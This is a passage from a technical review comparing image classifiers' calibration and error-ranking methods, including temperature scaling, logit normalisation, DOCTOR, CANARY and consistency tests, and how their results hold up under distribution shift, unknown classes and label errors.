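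The ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had little correlation, although both datasets consist of small photographs and the designs and recipe were the same. The rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 had no correlation, and among the 1,000 most accurate networks the correlation was negative. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which both have many classes, agreed somewhat better. Noise in the ECE estimates would weaken all these correlations but would not by itself make one negative.

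They repeated the test with 11 transformers, including Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and the smallest DeiT, DeiT-T. They started from weights trained on ImageNet-1k and trained each network for another 60 passes on each dataset. Again, ECE on ImageNet16-120 had little correlation with ECE on the other two datasets. This evidence is weaker because, with 11 networks, Kendall's correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The starting weights also came from different training recipes, so only the last stage of training was matched.

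Two other results affect how to interpret such rankings, including the one by Hesse and colleagues. A network's ECE rank before temperature scaling had almost no correlation with its rank afterwards, so a matched comparison of uncorrected networks is weak evidence of which design will be better calibrated once a user has fitted T. Rankings after scaling also changed with the number of bins, so some of the disagreement between the rankings before and after scaling must be noise.

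Second, most of the calibration measures they tried agreed with one another, but per-class errors computed with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions did not, and on ImageNet16-120 they were negatively correlated with the widely used measures. The adaptive error that makes up half of Hesse and colleagues' score is essentially this kind of error.

### Why equal training may not be fair training

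Using the same recipe for every network removes differences in training procedure, but the recipe may suit some networks better than others. Ninety passes over the data may be too few for a network with 64 channels per layer and more than enough for one with 8. Longer pretraining worsened BiT's calibration, so part of the effect of width in NATS-Bench could come from how fully each network was trained. Comparisons with transformers have the same problem, since recipes that suit a ResNet can leave transformers with poor accuracy.

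NATS-Bench also gives no evidence on how a design would respond to other recipes, and its networks are small and convolutional. The 19 networks trained with A1, A2 and A3 provide some of the missing evidence, but those recipes change several settings at once, so the results cannot show which setting matters. Neither study measured error ranking.

### Crossing architectures with recipes

Training every architecture with every recipe could settle the matter. Zhu and colleagues used this design on CIFAR-10, with four networks, four training methods and three runs of each combination. AUROC varied more with the training method than with the network. Averaged over the networks, it ranged from 0.844 with label smoothing to 0.922 with ordinary training. Averaged over the methods, it ranged only from 0.876 for ResNet-110 to 0.904 for WideResNet.

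The training method accounts for about 85% of the variance, the network for about 12%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. These shares depend on which methods and networks the study included. The method would matter much less without label smoothing, and the network might matter more if the study had included a transformer. The calculation also uses uncorrected confidence scores.

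A version for ImageNet could use ResNet-50, MobileNetV3-large, ShuffleNetV2 x2.0 and DeiT-S. The four recipes could be plain training alone, or with one addition: label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, or distillation. Five random starts per combination would make 80 training runs. Researchers would have to choose one optimiser and training length that work acceptably for every network, then repeat some runs with settings tuned for each network. The first set would show the effect of architecture under identical training, and the second would show the results users would get when a competent developer tunes each network.

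They would tune on 10,000 validation images and test on the other 40,000. For each network, they would measure calibration by ECE with several numbers of bins, before and after temperature scaling. They would measure error ranking by AUROC and AURC, first with MSP and then with the normalised logit. The table illustrates this with invented results for two networks and two recipes.

| Network | Recipe | AUROC with MSP | AUROC with normalised logit |
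|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | plain | 0.860 | 0.862 |
| ResNet-50 | label smoothing | 0.800 | 0.858 |
| DeiT-S | plain | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| DeiT-S | label smoothing | 0.845 | 0.868 |

With MSP, DeiT-S leads by 0.010 under plain training and by 0.045 under label smoothing, so comparing only the smoothed networks would greatly overstate the advantage of its design. After normalisation the lead is about 0.010 under both recipes, which is good evidence that architecture has a small effect. If the lead had disappeared, the design would have affected only how well MSP works.

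Repeated runs are essential for measuring a gap this small. If AUROC varied between random starts with a standard deviation of 0.003, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.002, so a lead of 0.010 would be easy to detect. With one run each, the standard error would be about 0.004, and a true lead of 0.005 could easily be measured as zero or as twice its size.

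## Whether a model's outputs contain enough to order its errors

Normalising the logits reverses much of the harm that training recipes do to MSP, but Wide-ResNet-50-2's corrected AUROC of 0.875 means that one in eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer is still in the wrong order. Some of these errors may be undetectable by any method. Others might be detectable with a better formula for the same logits, or only with information that the logits lack. The distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to tune a formula or build a separate error detector.

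### The distance from a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare a selective classifier with an ideal one that makes the same predictions but ranks them perfectly. The selective classification gap is the ideal classifier's accuracy minus the real one's at the same coverage. Averaged over all coverages, this gap equals the excess AURC.

Their main result is a five-term upper bound on this gap. Let q(x) be the chance that the network classifies image x correctly, and m(x) the chance that the best possible classifier would.

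- **Label noise** is the average of 1 − m(x) over the accepted images. Even the best classifier gets some ambiguous images wrong.
- **Limited capacity** is the average of m(x) − q(x) over the accepted images, the accuracy the network loses because it is not the best classifier.
- **Ranking error** is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong images. It is the average q(x) over the images with the highest q(x), minus the average over the images actually accepted.
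- **Sampling noise** is C√(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of test images, δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails and C is a constant.
- **The remainder** covers imperfect optimisation and distribution shift, along with smaller effects such as tied scores and a threshold that misses its target coverage.

(The capacity term here follows their verbal definition. Their printed formula for two classes gives the largest possible penalty to a network that correctly predicts class 0 for an image that certainly belongs to it.)

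Suppose a network labels 100 images, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. It is right on 95% of the easy images and 60% of the hard ones, while the best classifier would be right on 97% and 80%. The network's overall accuracy is 81%, so at 60% coverage an ideal ordering of its answers would include no errors. The table compares a mediocre confidence score with one that accepts exactly the easy images, ignoring sampling noise and the remainder.

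| | Mediocre score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard images accepted | 45 and 15 | 60 and 0 |
| Accuracy on accepted images | 86.25% | 95% |
| Gap to the ideal | 13.75 points | 5 points |
| Label noise | 7.25 | 3 |
| Limited capacity | 6.5 | 2 |
| Ranking error | 8.75 | 0 |
| Sum of the three terms | 22.5 | 5 |

The terms in Rabanser and Papernot's bound, which they call an "error budget", are not separate shares of the gap. With the mediocre score, the label noise and capacity terms alone add up to the full 13.75-point gap, and the ranking term is added to that. A better ranking also reduces the other two terms, because both are averages over the accepted images.

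A different split is exact for a fixed network. Ranking error accounts for 8.75 of the 13.75 points, and the other 5 come from errors on easy images that look just like the correct answers. No confidence score based only on each image's difficulty could remove those 5 points. Nobody knows q(x) on ImageNet, so researchers cannot calculate this split directly there.

### What the experiments show

Rabanser and Papernot first tested the effects of label noise and model capacity on "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. Making the crescents overlap widened the gap, as did replacing a small neural network with logistic regression, which can only learn a straight boundary.

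Real images gave similar results. On versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, selective accuracy was lower for the images with the most disagreement. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, a small convolutional network had a larger gap than a ResNet-18 or a WideResNet-50.

The capacity result partly reflects the measure itself, since excess AURC tends to favour accurate networks. It also does not hold for every released checkpoint. Excess AURC under MSP, calculated from the accuracies and NAURCs given earlier, is 0.043 for ResNet-34 and 0.055 for the larger ResNet-50. Logit normalisation lowers ResNet-50's value to 0.029, so its extra capacity reduces the gap only once the confidence score is corrected.

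A further experiment on CIFAR-100 compared four ways of obtaining confidence, using the same three designs:

- plain MSP;
- MSP after temperature scaling;
- self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain images during training;
- a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks.

Temperature scaling improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training slightly improved both, and ensembles reduced the gap most. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that closing the gap requires methods that reorder predictions, usually using richer information than a single network's softmax output.

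The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. An ensemble changes the predicted labels as well as their order, so some of its gain may come from higher accuracy. The experiment also doesn't test whether a better formula could have produced the same ordering from one network's logits.

### When calibration changes the order

Some calibration methods cannot improve the ranking. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. It may turn 0.8 into 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.85, but it cannot move the first prediction above the second. Histogram binning can make the ranking worse because it gives every prediction in a bin the same confidence, which erases their order.

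Temperature scaling is different because it acts on the logits before the softmax combines them. If gⱼ is the top logit minus the logit of class j, then

MSP at temperature T = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ/T))

where the sum runs over every class except the predicted one. With two classes the sum has one term, so the image with the larger gap between its logits has the higher confidence at every temperature. With more classes, the order can change, as the earlier example with thirty weak rivals showed. A simpler case with four classes makes it possible to find the temperature at which this happens.

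| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0, −20, −20 | 0.818 | 0.977 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.711 | 0.980 |

At T = 1, the second image's three rivals together have more probability than the first image's single, closer rival. Lowering T increases the effect of each gap's size relative to the number of rivals. The two confidences are equal at T = 0.5/ln 3, or about 0.455, and the second image ranks higher at every lower temperature.

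Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that such reversals occur and give a three-class example. They argue that reversals are rare because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures and for finely tuned logits. But two inputs change places whenever the temperature at which their confidences are equal lies between 1 and the fitted T. In the three-class example, the reversal happens at a temperature of about 1.7 and persists at every higher one.

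The effect can be substantial on ImageNet. Galil and colleagues found AUROC gains mostly in networks with a fitted temperature below 1. These gains closed most of the gap between the model families with the worst uncertainty estimates and the mediocre ones, though the order of the families changed little.

This is compatible with Rabanser and Papernot's result. Like Zhu and colleagues, they tested CIFAR networks, which usually need a temperature above 1 when trained conventionally. The number of classes probably matters too, because there are more small probabilities to add up with 1,000 classes than with 100.

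Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, state that temperature scaling leaves MSP's ranking unchanged. That is true for two classes but not in general. It nearly holds in their experiments, which use datasets with four to ten classes. The largest change in average AUROC was from 0.950 to 0.951, on the ten-class photograph dataset STL-10.

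The gains from temperature scaling and normalisation show that the logits contain more useful information than plain MSP uses, but they don't show that the logits contain everything a detector could use.

### DOCTOR and the full set of probabilities

MSP discards all but the largest probability, so an obvious improvement would be to use the rest. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, proposed two rules for rejecting predictions. The first starts from the sum of the squared probabilities,

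g = Σᵢ pᵢ²

and rejects a prediction when (1 − g)/g exceeds a threshold. The second does the same with MSP in place of g.

In the plain setting, where a detector has only the probabilities as input, neither rule ranks predictions in a new way. The first rule's ratio, (1 − g)/g, falls as g rises, so it orders predictions exactly as g does. The quantity 1 − g is the Gini impurity, a long-established measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. By the same argument, the second rule orders predictions exactly as MSP does, so the two have the same AUROC.

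The Gini score and MSP can rank predictions differently. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another has 0.6 followed by four values of 0.1. MSP is 0.6 for both, but g is 0.52 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the Gini score ranks the first as more reliable. The margin between the top two probabilities gives the opposite ranking, at 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If the probabilities were accurate, both predictions would be right 60% of the time and there would be no reason to rank one above the other. Using probabilities beyond the largest therefore helps only if it compensates for a particular error in them.

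The Gini score does not fix the error that logit normalisation corrects. For the two images used earlier to explain normalisation, MSP was wrongly higher for the near-tie (0.67) than for the clear winner (0.52). The Gini score g is also wrongly higher for the near-tie, at 0.51 compared with 0.27 for the clear winner.

Granese and colleagues also tested a setting in which the detector can use the network's gradients to alter the input slightly before scoring it. The equivalence then fails, because the network gives the altered image different probabilities. They report that DOCTOR beat the other methods they tested in both settings, and that it reduced the rate of wrongly rejected predictions by up to 4% when it could alter the input. Recent comparisons without altered inputs are less favourable to DOCTOR, as the ImageNet results below show.

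### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and runs the same image through the network many times. If the outputs vary, the prediction may be unreliable. This method collects extra information about the network, unlike a new formula for the logits.

Galil and colleagues ran 30 passes per image and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the resulting probabilities, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ. This consistently gave lower AUROC and worse selective performance than MSP from the same networks. They found the method more useful for recognising images of classes absent from the training data.

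The comparison replaces MSP with entropy as well as adding the random passes, so the switch to entropy may explain part of the drop. With ordinary single passes, Kalita and Singh measured an average AUROC of 0.870 for entropy and 0.876 for MSP across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset. Either way, a developer who ran 30 passes would get a worse ranking of errors than one pass provides.

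### CANARY and the features behind the logits

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, adds a second score to MSP. It computes this score from the features, which are the numbers a classifier's last layer uses to compute the logits. ViT-B/16 has 768 features. CANARY needs no further training of the network and works as follows.

1. Collect the features of the training images that the network classifies correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
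2. Remove those directions from each image's features. What remains is the residual.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class.
4. Convert the distance and MSP into values between 0 and 1 by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images. Low values mean an unusual image or unusually low confidence.
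5. Combine the logarithms of the two values, using a weight w for MSP and 1 − w for the distance. Choose w to maximise AUROC on validation images.

If w is 0.8, an image scoring 0.30 on MSP and 0.02 on the distance gets a combined score of 0.8 ln 0.30 + 0.2 ln 0.02 = −1.75. An image scoring 0.25 on MSP and 0.60 on the distance gets −1.21, so it ranks higher even though its MSP is lower.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five main networks, running 77 tests per network on altered or unusual images. The table gives average AUROCs for CANARY, with DOCTOR's for comparison. Two of the DOCTOR figures are calculated from averages for groups of tests.

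| Network | Weight on MSP | MSP | DOCTOR | CANARY | CANARY's gain over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8514 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8391 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8520 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8246 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8286 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

CANARY's gains are small but hold across these networks. It matched or beat MSP's AUROC in 379 of the 385 tests and never fell more than 0.0002 below it. DOCTOR was worse than MSP on four of the five networks. On ResNet-50, a simpler method did as well as CANARY, with an AUROC of 0.8407. The simpler method uses the size of the residual without comparing it to the predicted class.

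Other uses of the features are riskier. A score called fDBD, based on how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes, beat CANARY on all five networks for drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. On other kinds of images, it scored up to 0.066 below MSP, so a developer would have to know which kind to expect before choosing fDBD. CANARY mostly avoids such losses because its combined score depends heavily on MSP.

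Shin and Kim attribute the gains to a "blind spot" in MSP. MSP responds to small changes in ViT-B/16's features along only one direction out of 768. The same is true of any single smooth score, including a distance, so this does not show that the logits have lost information.

ViT-B/16's last layer turns 768 features into 1,000 logits, and Shin and Kim acknowledge that such a layer can preserve all the information in the features. If it does, the features can be recovered from the logits by solving a set of linear equations, so a sufficiently complicated function of the logits could reproduce CANARY's distance. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so its last layer must discard at least 1,048 directions. Its gain was still only 0.0012, which suggests that little of the discarded information helps this method find errors.

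CANARY's largest gain was on an EfficientNet, a family whose logits often need correction. Its gains also tended to be larger where MSP ranked errors poorly on ordinary images. Both patterns are what one would expect if CANARY partly compensates for a bad confidence formula instead of supplying information the model's outputs lack.

The published comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because its baselines include neither temperature-scaled MSP nor the normalised logit. On ordinary images, normalisation raised MobileNetV2's AUROC by about 0.04, several times CANARY's best average gain, although the networks and images differ. Normalisation is also easier to deploy because CANARY has to store about 0.6 gigabytes of training features for ViT-B/16, though CANARY adds only about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

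CANARY also cannot distinguish an error from a correct answer when an image of one class has features typical of another, because the image's distance will be small. A better formula for combining CANARY's scores would not fix this.

### Testing a prediction on altered copies

If rotating an image by two degrees changes a model's prediction, that prediction seems less trustworthy. Kalita and Singh tested this idea with six mild alterations: a small rotation, extra brightness, extra contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two quantities, the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged and 1 minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six altered copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2, or 0.89.

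The tests of the score used small datasets of photographs and retinal scans, not ImageNet. Many of the networks were ImageNet models with the last layer replaced and retrained. The table gives the average AUROC on unaltered test images. The margin is the gap between the top two logits.

| Networks | MSP | Margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
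| ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and Swin-B | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| 13 mixed networks, retrained on CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |

Consistency was worse than MSP in every group, and it took seven passes per image instead of one. For the four convolutional designs in the first row, temperature-scaled MSP scored 0.876, the same as plain MSP, so consistency was worse than the tuned score too.

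Stability also did little to identify confident errors. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, the share of copies that kept their label had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance, compared with 0.773 for the margin. These results do not support the intuition that confident errors are fragile, though they are based on only about 15 errors per run.

Kalita and Singh explain the failure with an inequality. For the label to change, the top logit must fall and a rival must rise by enough to close the margin between them. If the vector of changes in all the logits has length d, it can reduce the margin by at most √2 × d. A change of length 2 can reduce the margin by at most 2.83, so it cannot change the label when the margin is 3.

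Whether a predicted label changes when the image is altered depends on the original margin and on how far the logits move. The margin is known without altering the image, so consistency can add information only if the logits tend to move by different amounts for right and wrong predictions that had the same original logits. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found that the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515.

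Averaging confidence over the altered copies can work better than checking whether they agree. For the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over flipped and slightly shifted copies scored 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. This is the clearest gain from extra passes on ordinary images, but it did not appear in the group of 13 mixed networks, where both methods scored 0.865.

Consistency became useful when noise had corrupted the image. On four kinds of noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring the image was the most useful alteration, probably because it removes some of the noise and exposes predictions that depended on it. But a combined detector benefited little from consistency unless it was trained on labelled examples of similar noise. When Kalita and Singh trained it only on clean images, adding consistency raised AUROC by 0.009.

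### Measuring what the logits leave out

Rabanser and Papernot describe a more direct test of whether a confidence score misses information, in which a second model is trained to predict, for each image, whether the classifier is right. If the second model ranks the classifier's errors better than the confidence score does, its inputs contain information that the score doesn't use. If no such model can do better, little ranking error remains.

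Kalita and Singh ran a limited version of this test. They trained a logistic model to predict errors from MSP and the margin, then added the consistency measures. Adding label stability raised AUROC by 0.001, while adding both label stability and the change in confidence lowered it by 0.001 relative to the original model. On clean images, the consistency measures therefore added almost nothing to MSP and the margin, which any developer can compute from the logits.

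Testing this on an ImageNet classifier would require training three error predictors, one on the normalised logit, one on all 1,000 logits, and one on the logits and features together. If the second outperformed the first, that would mean there is a better formula than the normalised logit. If the third outperformed the second, that would mean the features hold useful information that the second predictor could not extract from the logits.

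Finding enough errors to train a predictor is difficult. A network with 80% accuracy makes about 2,000 errors on 10,000 held-out images, which is few for a predictor with 1,000 or more inputs. Granese and colleagues avoided training a detector for this reason. A predictor that beat the normalised logit would show that the outputs contain information the logit misses, but one that failed to beat it might have had too little training data.

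## Whether a ranking of models holds on new images and other tasks

Most of the comparisons so far use the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and a developer's own images will differ from them. The lighting may be worse, the camera may add noise, or the pictures may show objects outside the 1,000 classes. Researchers call such changes distribution shift. A model chosen for its reliability on ImageNet is a good choice only if it is still more reliable than the other models under these changes.

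Four test sets keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures, so researchers can run existing checkpoints on them without retraining:

- **ImageNetV2** has 10,000 new photographs, which its makers collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.
- **ImageNet-C** applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as blur, pixelation and compression, to the validation images at five levels of severity.
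- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
- **ImageNet-A** has 7,500 photographs from 200 classes, which its makers selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. That makes it a poor basis for comparing ResNets with other designs.

### Calibration under shift

Minderer and colleagues ran their models on all four sets. They fitted each temperature on ordinary ImageNet images only, as a developer who can't foresee the shift would have to. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as corruption increased, but ECE changed much less than the error rate. Calibration deteriorated more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families.

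After temperature scaling, the larger networks in most families had slightly higher ECE than the smaller ones on clean images but lower ECE on heavily corrupted ones. A small ViT chosen for its low ECE on ImageNet could therefore be worse calibrated than a larger one on poor-quality photographs.

The models that no other model beat on both accuracy and ECE on ImageNet mostly remained unbeaten on the three sets of new images. More accurate models also tended to be better calibrated on those sets, and this link was much clearer than on ImageNet.

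Part of that link may arise because small bins inflate ECE, and inflate it more for less accurate networks. ImageNetV2 has 100 images per bin, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance are about twice as large as for the 40,000 ImageNet images in the same study. This bias matters less for ImageNet-C, which has 40,000 images for each corruption.

A network that starts out underconfident can also appear to become better calibrated as images move away from its training data, because most networks become more overconfident under that shift. Suppose a network has 80% accuracy and 70% average confidence on clean images, then 65% accuracy and 62% confidence on blurred ones. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3, although the network has not become any better at judging its answers. Minderer and colleagues saw this pattern in a family of EfficientNets trained with label smoothing.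 After temperature scaling, the EfficientNets' calibration got worse under corruption, as it did for every other family.

These results say little about small networks or DeiT, because the study included no MobileNets, ShuffleNets or DeiTs.

### What a decision costs

When one model is more accurate and another is better calibrated, Minderer and colleagues recommend the more accurate one. It usually had a lower overall penalty in the comparisons described earlier, which assign one penalty to each mistake and another to each rejected image. A large ViT had a lower overall penalty than a small one at every penalty setting and rejection rate they tried, despite its higher ECE. The results on ImageNet-R were mostly the same.

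Suppose each ViT rejects 200 of 1,000 images, and the penalty is 1 for a rejection and 5 for a mistake. If the larger ViT makes 40 mistakes on the 800 images it answers and the smaller makes 75, their total penalties are 200 + 5 × 40 = 400 and 200 + 5 × 75 = 575.

Rejections add the same 200 to both models' totals, because the analysis compares them at equal rejection rates. The model with the lower total is therefore always the one with fewer mistakes among its answers, which depends on accuracy and error ranking. Calibration has no direct effect on the total. Lowering all of one model's confidences by ten points would leave its total unchanged, so the analysis can't show that calibration is unimportant.

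Calibration matters to a user who sets the rejection threshold from the model's probabilities. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a rejection, the user should accept an answer when its chance of being right is above 90%. Suppose the model is 93% confident on shifted images but only 80% accurate. The user would accept its answers, even though accepting them is on average twice as bad as rejecting them. With calibrated probabilities, the user would have rejected those images.

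### Error ranking under shift

When models are compared on error ranking, their order on ImageNetV2 is much the same as on ImageNet. Cattelan and Silva tuned logit normalisation on ImageNet images and applied it unchanged to ImageNetV2. Networks that had gained from it on ImageNet gained by similar amounts on the new images. Across the 84 networks, corrected NAURC on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.983.

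NAURC got worse for every network, which Cattelan and Silva attribute to lower accuracy. Less accurate networks already have worse corrected NAURCs on ImageNet, and networks that lose accuracy under distribution shift follow the same trend. Six networks tested on ImageNet-C, from AlexNet to a large ConvNeXt, also followed this trend.

Despite the high correlation, two networks with similar NAURCs on ImageNet could easily swap ranks on ImageNetV2. The 84 networks vary widely in accuracy, and ImageNetV2 is a mild shift because it was designed to replicate the original dataset. Both make a high correlation more likely. ImageNetV2 also has 10,000 images instead of 50,000, so its sampling error is more than twice as large.

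The table shows what a ResNet-50 must give up to regain its original accuracy of 80.8%. The ImageNet-C row averages results across all 15 corruptions at severity level 2 of 5.

| Images | Accuracy without rejection | Coverage at 80.8% accuracy, MSP | Coverage at 80.8% accuracy, normalised logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 58.6% |

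The ResNet-50 makes about 3,020 errors on ImageNetV2's 10,000 images. With the normalised logit, a user regains the original accuracy by rejecting about 2,130 images, of which about 1,520 are errors. With MSP, the user must reject about 240 more images. The advantage of normalisation is larger on the corrupted images.

These coverages assume that the user knows where to set the threshold, which requires labels for the shifted images. A threshold carried over from ImageNet would not work here, because the network reaches 80.8% accuracy on ImageNet by classifying every image, and doing the same on ImageNetV2 gives only 69.8%.

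### New tasks

A new task usually means new classes, so developers have to retrain at least part of the network. Rankings by ECE then seem much less dependable, since they agreed only weakly between datasets in Tao and colleagues' experiments.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including wildlife photographs, chest X-rays, mammograms and tissue slides. The dataset shifts were real, such as a change of scanner, staining method or location. The networks trained from scratch included ResNets, a MobileNet and a ViT. The main results average over architectures, so they compare calibration methods but do not show which architecture is best.

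For a single network, the most effective method was to add some irrelevant images when fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration under shift, even for medical scans that look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift.

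On five of the eight tasks, however, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on familiar images. This is likely because no label is right for a texture, so fitting the temperature to textures lowers confidence on all images. Suppose a network is 90% confident and 90% accurate on familiar scans, but 85% confident and 70% accurate on scans from a new machine. Lowering its confidence by 8 points cuts the gap between confidence and accuracy from 15 points to 7 on the new scans, but creates an 8-point gap on the familiar ones. A developer who compared methods only on familiar images would reject this change.

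Training methods that lower confidence had a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which penalises very confident outputs. Without later correction, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Once they calibrated the networks after training, no loss consistently beat ordinary training. They did not test error ranking, so these results do not contradict the evidence that label smoothing damages it.

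Pretraining and ensembles were safer ways to improve calibration. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, were better calibrated under shift whichever correction followed. Further tests indicated that this was due to the pretraining rather than the size of the networks. Averaging three networks also improved calibration. In ensembles, the texture images often made calibration worse, and the best approach was to fit an ordinary temperature for each network before averaging.

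### Images from unknown classes

If a picture shows something outside the 1,000 classes, every label the network can give is wrong, so its confidence should be low. But a network that tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than its right ones on images from those classes may still be confident about unfamiliar objects.

In the earlier version of their study, Galil and colleagues tested how well 484 ImageNet classifiers detected unknown classes as well as errors on known ones. They grouped the unknown classes by how hard they were for each network to detect, to test every network on both easy and hard cases. The same models led on both tasks. ViTs did best, and distillation helped more than any other training method they examined. Galil and colleagues later moved the work on unknown classes into a companion study, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and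 its application to ImageNet* (2023).

The ViTs' lead on known classes did not extend to DeiT, so a developer should not assume that DeiT shares their advantage on unknown classes.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) scored the detection of misclassified images and of unknown-class images together. In their version of selective risk, every unknown-class image that the system answers counts as a mistake, while coverage is the share of known-class images it answers. Suppose a system receives 1,000 known images and 200 unknown ones. It answers 700 of the known images, getting 35 wrong, and 40 of the unknown ones. Its coverage is 70% and its risk is (35 + 40) / 740, or 10.1%. Without the unknown images, its risk would be 35 / 700, or 5%.

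With MSP as the confidence score, DeiT-B had an AURC of 0.241 on ImageNet images mixed with unknown classes that resembled ImageNet's, and 0.098 when the unknown classes were clearly different. None of the 18 other scores tested beat MSP on the similar classes, and only one beat it on the different classes. Many of those scores were designed to detect unknown classes, so specialised detectors did not make good all-purpose confidence scores. The comparison did not include the normalised logit.

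Li and colleagues recommend two scores with separate thresholds, one to detect unknown classes and one to detect errors. Adding a score based on the distance between an image's features and those of the known classes lowered DeiT-B's AURC to 0.226 and 0.077. These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, chosen with the test labels.

A fairer test on CIFAR-100 set the thresholds on one collection of unknown images and applied them to another. Using two scores together gave an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 and 24.9 for either one alone. F1 is high when most accepted answers are right and the system answers most known images correctly. Choosing the thresholds on the test images would have given 31.9, so setting them on a different kind of unknown image lowered F1 by much more than the second score raised it.

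Li and colleagues also compared training recipes. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned a large pretrained ViT on ImageNet. PixMix blends training images with pictures of textures and patterns, and AugMix blends several distorted copies of one image. SURE combines a form of mixup with several other methods, including sharpness-aware minimisation, and Li and colleagues revised it as SURE+. The table gives AURC on known classes and the chance that a random known-class image has a higher MSP than a random image from a clearly different unknown class.

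| Recipe | CIFAR-100, AURC | CIFAR-100, known above unknown | ImageNet, AURC | ImageNet, known above unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.062 | 79.3% | 0.028 | 90.6% |
| CutMix | 0.069 | 76.5% | 0.028 | 89.1% |
| PixMix | 0.060 | 81.0% | 0.027 | 90.0% |
| AugMix | 0.060 | 79.5% | 0.026 | 91.0% |
| SURE | 0.045 | 74.2% | 0.024 | 91.5% |
| SURE+ | 0.039 | 83.0% | 0.023 | 92.6% |

On ImageNet, SURE was the best existing recipe for both known and unknown classes. On CIFAR-100, it was the best existing recipe for known classes but the worst for clearly different unknown ones. The best recipe for known classes is often also the best for unknown ones, but a developer who expects unfamiliar objects needs to test for them separately. The table can't be used to rank architectures because it includes only one per dataset.

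CutMix, which DeiT's recipe uses, gave mixed results for known classes. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8% but worsened NAURC, which is calculated from accuracy and AURC, from 0.170 to 0.215. Results varied considerably between the three training runs. On ImageNet, NAURC barely changed, but fine-tuning a pretrained network for 20 passes may have limited any harm from CutMix.

### Wrong labels in the benchmark

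Every reliability measure in this comparison treats the benchmark's labels as correct. When a label is wrong, a confident prediction of the right class counts as a confident error.

Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*) used two sets of corrected labels to study this problem with 103 classifiers. According to the main set, 11.1% of the ImageNet validation labels are wrong, and according to the other, 15.7% are. Both rates are far higher than the five in 1,500 that ImageNet's organisers found in their own check. The exact rate is uncertain because the two sets agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

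Wrong labels are more common among a network's apparent errors than among all images. One ResNet-50's predictions differed from the benchmark label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels were wrong. When the predictions of all 66 classifiers in the main group differed from the label, the label was wrong 61% of the time. Guo calls keeping only the images that models fail on a "failure screen", and found that the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images halves.

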